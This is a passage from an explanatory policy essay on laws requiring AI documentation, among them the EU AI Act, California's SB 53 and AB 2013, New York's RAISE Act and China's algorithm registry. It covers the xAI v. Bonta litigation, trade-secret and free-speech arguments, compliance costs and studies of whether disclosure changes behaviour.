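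Under Article 13, businesses that use the system receive a separate set of instructions. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. They are the closer legal equivalent of a model card. The public gets only a short entry in an EU database, and only for some systems.

For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, the provider checks its own compliance before sale. This is close to the supplier's declaration that Arnold and colleagues borrowed for FactSheets, except that an authority can later demand the evidence. The Act also punishes false documents separately from missing ones, with fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

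None of this has been tested in practice, so any claim that Annex IV has protected people or crushed European start-ups is a forecast. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744. They now apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Omnibus also let more companies use the simplified technical documentation that the original Act reserved for small and medium-sized firms.

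### Frontier developers in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing those risks.

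SB 53 lets developers put the required information in a system card, so for most of the leading companies it made an existing practice compulsory. It matters more for companies that might skip a card. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model", but SB 53 defines the term by computing power rather than leaving it to the company. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

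The first prominent accusation of a breach came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The company replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy. It admitted the wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

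Whoever was right, a small outside group could check OpenAI's conduct against a document the company was legally required to follow. Under a voluntary promise, OpenAI would have risked embarrassment at worst. But only the state attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, and because companies write their own frameworks, they can make their commitments vague or change inconvenient ones if they publish a justification.

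The effect of California's SB 53 on what companies publish is hard to isolate. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, then published one on 20 August, more than a month before the governor signed the law. That card can't be attributed to the law, though the law may make it harder for xAI to omit the next one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers, which may give the state more capacity to read what they submit.

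### China's algorithm registry

Since March 2022, China has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and it has since extended registration to generative AI services. A company files a description of the algorithm and its own assessment of the security risks with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The public sees a much shorter entry that gives the algorithm's purpose and roughly how it works. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found from the registry's instruction manual that companies also had to tell the regulator about their training data and whether they used biometric information, details that the public entries left out. The registry is evidence that a government can routinely collect such documents from large technology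 companies. It is much weaker evidence about whether the documents make algorithms safer, because outsiders can't read the full filings or see what officials do with them.

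## The legal and policy arguments over compulsion

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data publicly, whereas Chinese companies describe theirs to a regulator. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, has sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing the law. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, tests whether compulsory documentation takes trade secrets and whether it violates free speech.

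AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system it has offered to Californians since 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the twelve items that the summary must include:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
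3. the number of data points, in ranges if necessary
4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
10. when the developer collected the data
11. when it first used the datasets
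12. whether it used synthetic data

The law has no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) says the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

### Trade secrets

A developer may spend a great deal on experiments to find out which data improves a model, and a rival that learns the answer can skip those experiments. Simpson (2026) reports in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI told the court its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect.

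The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that a company's claim depends on whether it could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. This helps xAI because AB 2013 covers models released more than two years before the governor signed the law.

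But the law might not require a company to reveal any secrets. xAI's competitors OpenAI and Anthropic also have secrets to protect, yet both posted summaries without suing. The table draws on OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* and on two accounts of Anthropic's document, Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* A token is a word or part of a word.

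| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Much the same, with the detail that a web crawler collects the public pages |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | Some data may be protected | Some data may be covered by others' rights |
| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | Refers readers to its model cards |
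| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Datasets named | None | None |

xAI's own California disclosure also lists only broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties. If the state accepts summaries like these, Sokhansanj points out, xAI would probably have to show that its own summary must reveal more than its competitors' do. District judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

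xAI has also disclosed more in Europe than its argument would suggest. xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* reports more than a billion training images, some of them from the social network X. It adds that the extra training for Grok 4.6 used anonymised records of people's work in Cursor, a programming tool. A rival might well find that useful. The European summary doesn't prove that xAI could safely publish a full list of its datasets, but it makes it harder to believe that any description at all would ruin the company.

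Trade secrecy is a good reason to limit the detail in a public summary, or to let developers redact it as California's SB 53 does, but not to withhold most of a model card. Competitors can't, for example, rebuild a smile detector from its error rate on older men or from a warning not to use it for judging emotion.

### Compelled speech

American courts treat a law that forces a company to publish information as a regulation of the company's speech, and the outcome often depends on which of three tests they apply. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the tests.

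| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law falls |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without undue burden | The law survives |

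xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that AB 2013 dictates what developers must say and tries to influence the views its models express by targeting the data that goes into them. As evidence it cited a passage about "implicit and explicit biases" in training data. Bernal replied that the passage came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law itself mentions bias. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A customer with medical questions, for example, might want to know whether a model had learned from medical data.

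His ruling was only a partial victory for California. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Evidence at trial might show that consumers get little from high-level summaries, or that the law requires more than necessary.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. Her question is fair because, if helping customers compare products is enough to justify requiring a disclosure, a state could demand almost anything about how a company works.

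Another panel of the same court had drawn one such limit nine days earlier, in a case about California's climate disclosure laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) summarises the split decision. Large companies must still report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, disclosures that the majority treated as factual commercial speech. The state probably can't make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of the financial risks they face from climate change. The majority considered the risk assessments subjective because companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

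The ruling is preliminary and did not concern AI, so applying it to model cards is guesswork. By analogy, requiring a developer to describe its own training data or error rates seems fairly safe from legal challenge. Requiring a forecast of catastrophic risk seems less safe, which could matter for SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California could answer that SB 53 requires companies to summarise assessments of their own products, and that these summaries are more closely tied to what they sell than a view on future climate policy is. A small company that fine-tunes somebody else's model might also object to describing data it never saw.

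Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require developers to disclose facts rather than judgments. This is sensible legal advice, but deciding which uses of a model are unsafe takes judgment, and developers on Hugging Face already described training far more often than limitations. A law confined to the legally safest facts might mostly compel what developers publish anyway.

The climate case also shows that evidence about whether disclosure works can decide whether requiring it is lawful. The judges credited studies in which companies required to report their own emissions cut them by about 7% to 8%. California had no comparable evidence for suppliers' emissions, which counted against it. Nobody has produced an equivalent figure for AI documentation. A company challenging a model card law could quote the US government's statement that it had no public evidence of anyone opening the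 model cards in health software.

AB 2013's supporters argue that training data matters to anyone judging a model. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a brief warning that undisclosed data can conceal illegal material and "benchmark contamination", where a model has been trained on the questions used to test it. This is a strong argument for disclosing training data in general, but a weaker one for AB 2013, since none of its twelve items covers test questions.

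A broad victory for xAI could threaten other laws besides AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that it would undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law. Two advocates quoted there expect California to win, though both work for groups that support the state's side. A narrower ruling, that AB 2013 is too vague or takes trade secrets, would do less damage to other laws.

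### Complying without informing

xAI's remaining claim is that developers can't tell what AB 2013 requires. Its complaint asks whether a company may name "the Internet" as a source or must specify the Library of Congress, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. Bernal thought the list of twelve items probably made the law clear enough, and noticed that xAI used the supposedly confusing word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint. He left some questions open, including whether data used in "development" differs from data used in "training".

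Vague rules worry companies that fear a lawsuit, but also let companies publish very little. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, argues that Anthropic's summary of its training data falls short of the law's minimum. The law requires companies to say whether the data includes aggregate consumer information, and Anthropic answers that it may, to the extent that the collected data contains it. Anthropic refers readers to its model cards for collection dates, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. The summary's figure of "billions of tokens" is probably a severe understatement, given that Meta trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The summary also contains nothing specific about the pirated books that came to light in a copyright case against the company. Software for detecting AI-written text classified the whole document as machine-written. Johnston still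 thinks it may be the best of the three, because OpenAI's and xAI's summaries are just as vague and less detailed.

No court or regulator has said whether these summaries comply, and the term "high-level" gives the companies a plausible defence. But Johnston's criticism does show that a reader learns little from them that wasn't already common knowledge.

A fixed template makes evasion more visible. OpenAI's California page describes all its systems together, while the company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers the EU's questions for a named model. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* found that the template's questions about sources revealed real differences between developers. Its size bands were less useful, because the top band starts so low that very different models share it. Even with the template, the largest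 developers have received mediocre grades for their summaries.

A company can also mislead with true test results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before it released Llama 4. A developer that tries many versions and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. Fixing the metrics in advance, as Arnold and colleagues propose for FactSheets, would prevent some of this, but a company can still train its models to do well on any test it knows about. Outside auditors could choose tests that the developer hasn't seen.

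Compulsory audits can fail too. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish independent bias audits of those tools. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

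### Cost and conflicting rules

The most detailed cost estimates come from a study that Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) prepared for the European Commission before it proposed the AI Act. For a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, they estimated that record-keeping and documentation would cost about €4,400 and information for users about €3,600, together just under 5% of the development cost. A company that also had to set up a quality management system from scratch would pay €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year.

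These figures are forecasts based on assumed hours and wages, and nobody can check them against actual costs until the high-risk rules apply. They suggest that producing the document costs less than the work behind it, as Liang and colleagues found with model cards. The larger expenses are testing and finding out where data came from when nobody recorded it at collection. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013* (2025) lists assembling the records among the main difficulties for developers.

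A fixed cost burdens small companies most, which is the best argument for exempting them. SB 53 already limits its heaviest duties to the largest developers. AB 2013 has no size threshold and no general exemption for models that anyone can download. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies another company's model for public use, so it can apply to a start-up with a few employees.

A company's size is a poor guide to the harm its software can do. A ten-person firm can sell a sepsis alert to hundreds of hospitals, which need to know its error rates as much as they would a large company's. Exempting harmless uses would make more sense than exempting small developers. For risky uses, a short standard form would spare small firms some of the cost while still informing their customers.

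Companies also complain that each government requires a different document. A large developer must summarize the same data once for the EU and again for California, and must also comply with SB 53 and soon the RAISE Act. A single national standard would be cheaper, but Congress has not passed one. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, first introduced in 2023, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure rules for the training data of major models. A bipartisan group introduced a new version in 2026. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in 2019 and three times since, would require large companies to assess the effects of their automated decisions and report to the commission.

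Neither has become law. Most bills fail, and these two also face a dispute over whether a federal rule should override state laws or set a minimum that states may exceed. Industry has little reason to accept a federal requirement that leaves the state requirements in place, while supporters of the state laws don't want a weaker federal law to replace them.

Attempts to override the states without replacing their rules have also had limited success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court. In the same order, he told officials to identify state disclosure laws that might violate the First Amendment and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting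 state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and AB 2013 was still in force in late November 2026.

The same administration asks for model cards when it is the customer. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies that buy large language models to obtain an acceptable use policy and model, system or data cards from the vendor (memorandum M-26-04), to help them avoid models with an ideological slant. The same month, the health department proposed removing model cards from hospital software. Purchasing rules avoid much of the dispute over compelled speech, because a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. They also give the document to someone who is about to make a decision. They don't help people who never buy the product, such as a job applicant whom the software rejects.

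### Whether disclosure changes anything

Some critics would object even to an honest, cheap and lawful model card. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, argue that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it or being able to change it. Disclosure can overwhelm people with detail and shift responsibility onto those least able to act. A rejected job applicant may read that a hiring tool makes more mistakes about people like her and still have no right to a second opinion. Even the developer may not understand why a complex model behaves as it does, and the model may have changed by the time anyone reads about it.

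Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014), two American law professors, argue against mandatory disclosure in general in *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They reviewed compulsory disclosures in areas such as mortgages, medical consent and online contracts, and concluded that people mostly don't read them, don't understand them when they do, and rarely decide better as a result. Each new form also competes with the others for attention. Legislators keep requiring disclosures because doing so looks like action, offends few people and costs the government little. A disclosure requirement may also replace a rule that would have worked. On this view, a law requiring model cards could be worse than no law if it let a legislature avoid banning a dangerous use.

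*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines many of the same kinds of policy and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that disclosure works when it reaches people as they are making a decision, in a form they can use, and when their choices then give the discloser a reason to improve. One of its best examples is Los Angeles County, which has required restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows since 1998. An early study linked the grades to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later found that a salmonella outbreak just before the grades began had created the apparent improvement, which makes the example doubtful, though the theory is still plausible.

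The two books disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither gives much reason to expect that a long system card written for the general public would work, but both allow that experts could read one on other people's behalf. A hospital's procurement team, a journalist or a company that rates software can turn a technical document into a simple choice.

Studies of food labels provide the best data on who responds to disclosure. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies and measured changes in what people ate separately from changes in what manufacturers put in the food.

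| Who changed | Measure | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Energy intake | −6.6% |
| Consumers | Total fat intake | −10.6% |
| Consumers | Vegetables eaten | +13.5% |
| Manufacturers | Sodium in products | −8.9% |
| Manufacturers | Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% |

Consumers changed their diets modestly, while manufacturers removed most of the artificial trans fat, which benefited even shoppers who never read a label. The trans fat result rests on only three studies, and manufacturers did not significantly change several other ingredients. The analysis also found no significant difference between voluntary and compulsory labels, so it supports labelling more clearly than it supports making it compulsory.

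Trans fat was an unusually easy target because it was a single measurable ingredient with a bad reputation and available substitutes. The nearest equivalent in an AI model is a high error rate for a particular group. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the face-analysis programs whose failures had prompted the first model card. After Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates and named the companies, all three companies released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The comparison is small, but it suggests that publishing error rates by group can make developers fix their products. In this case, outsiders chose the test and published the results, whereas most documentation laws leave both to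 the developer.
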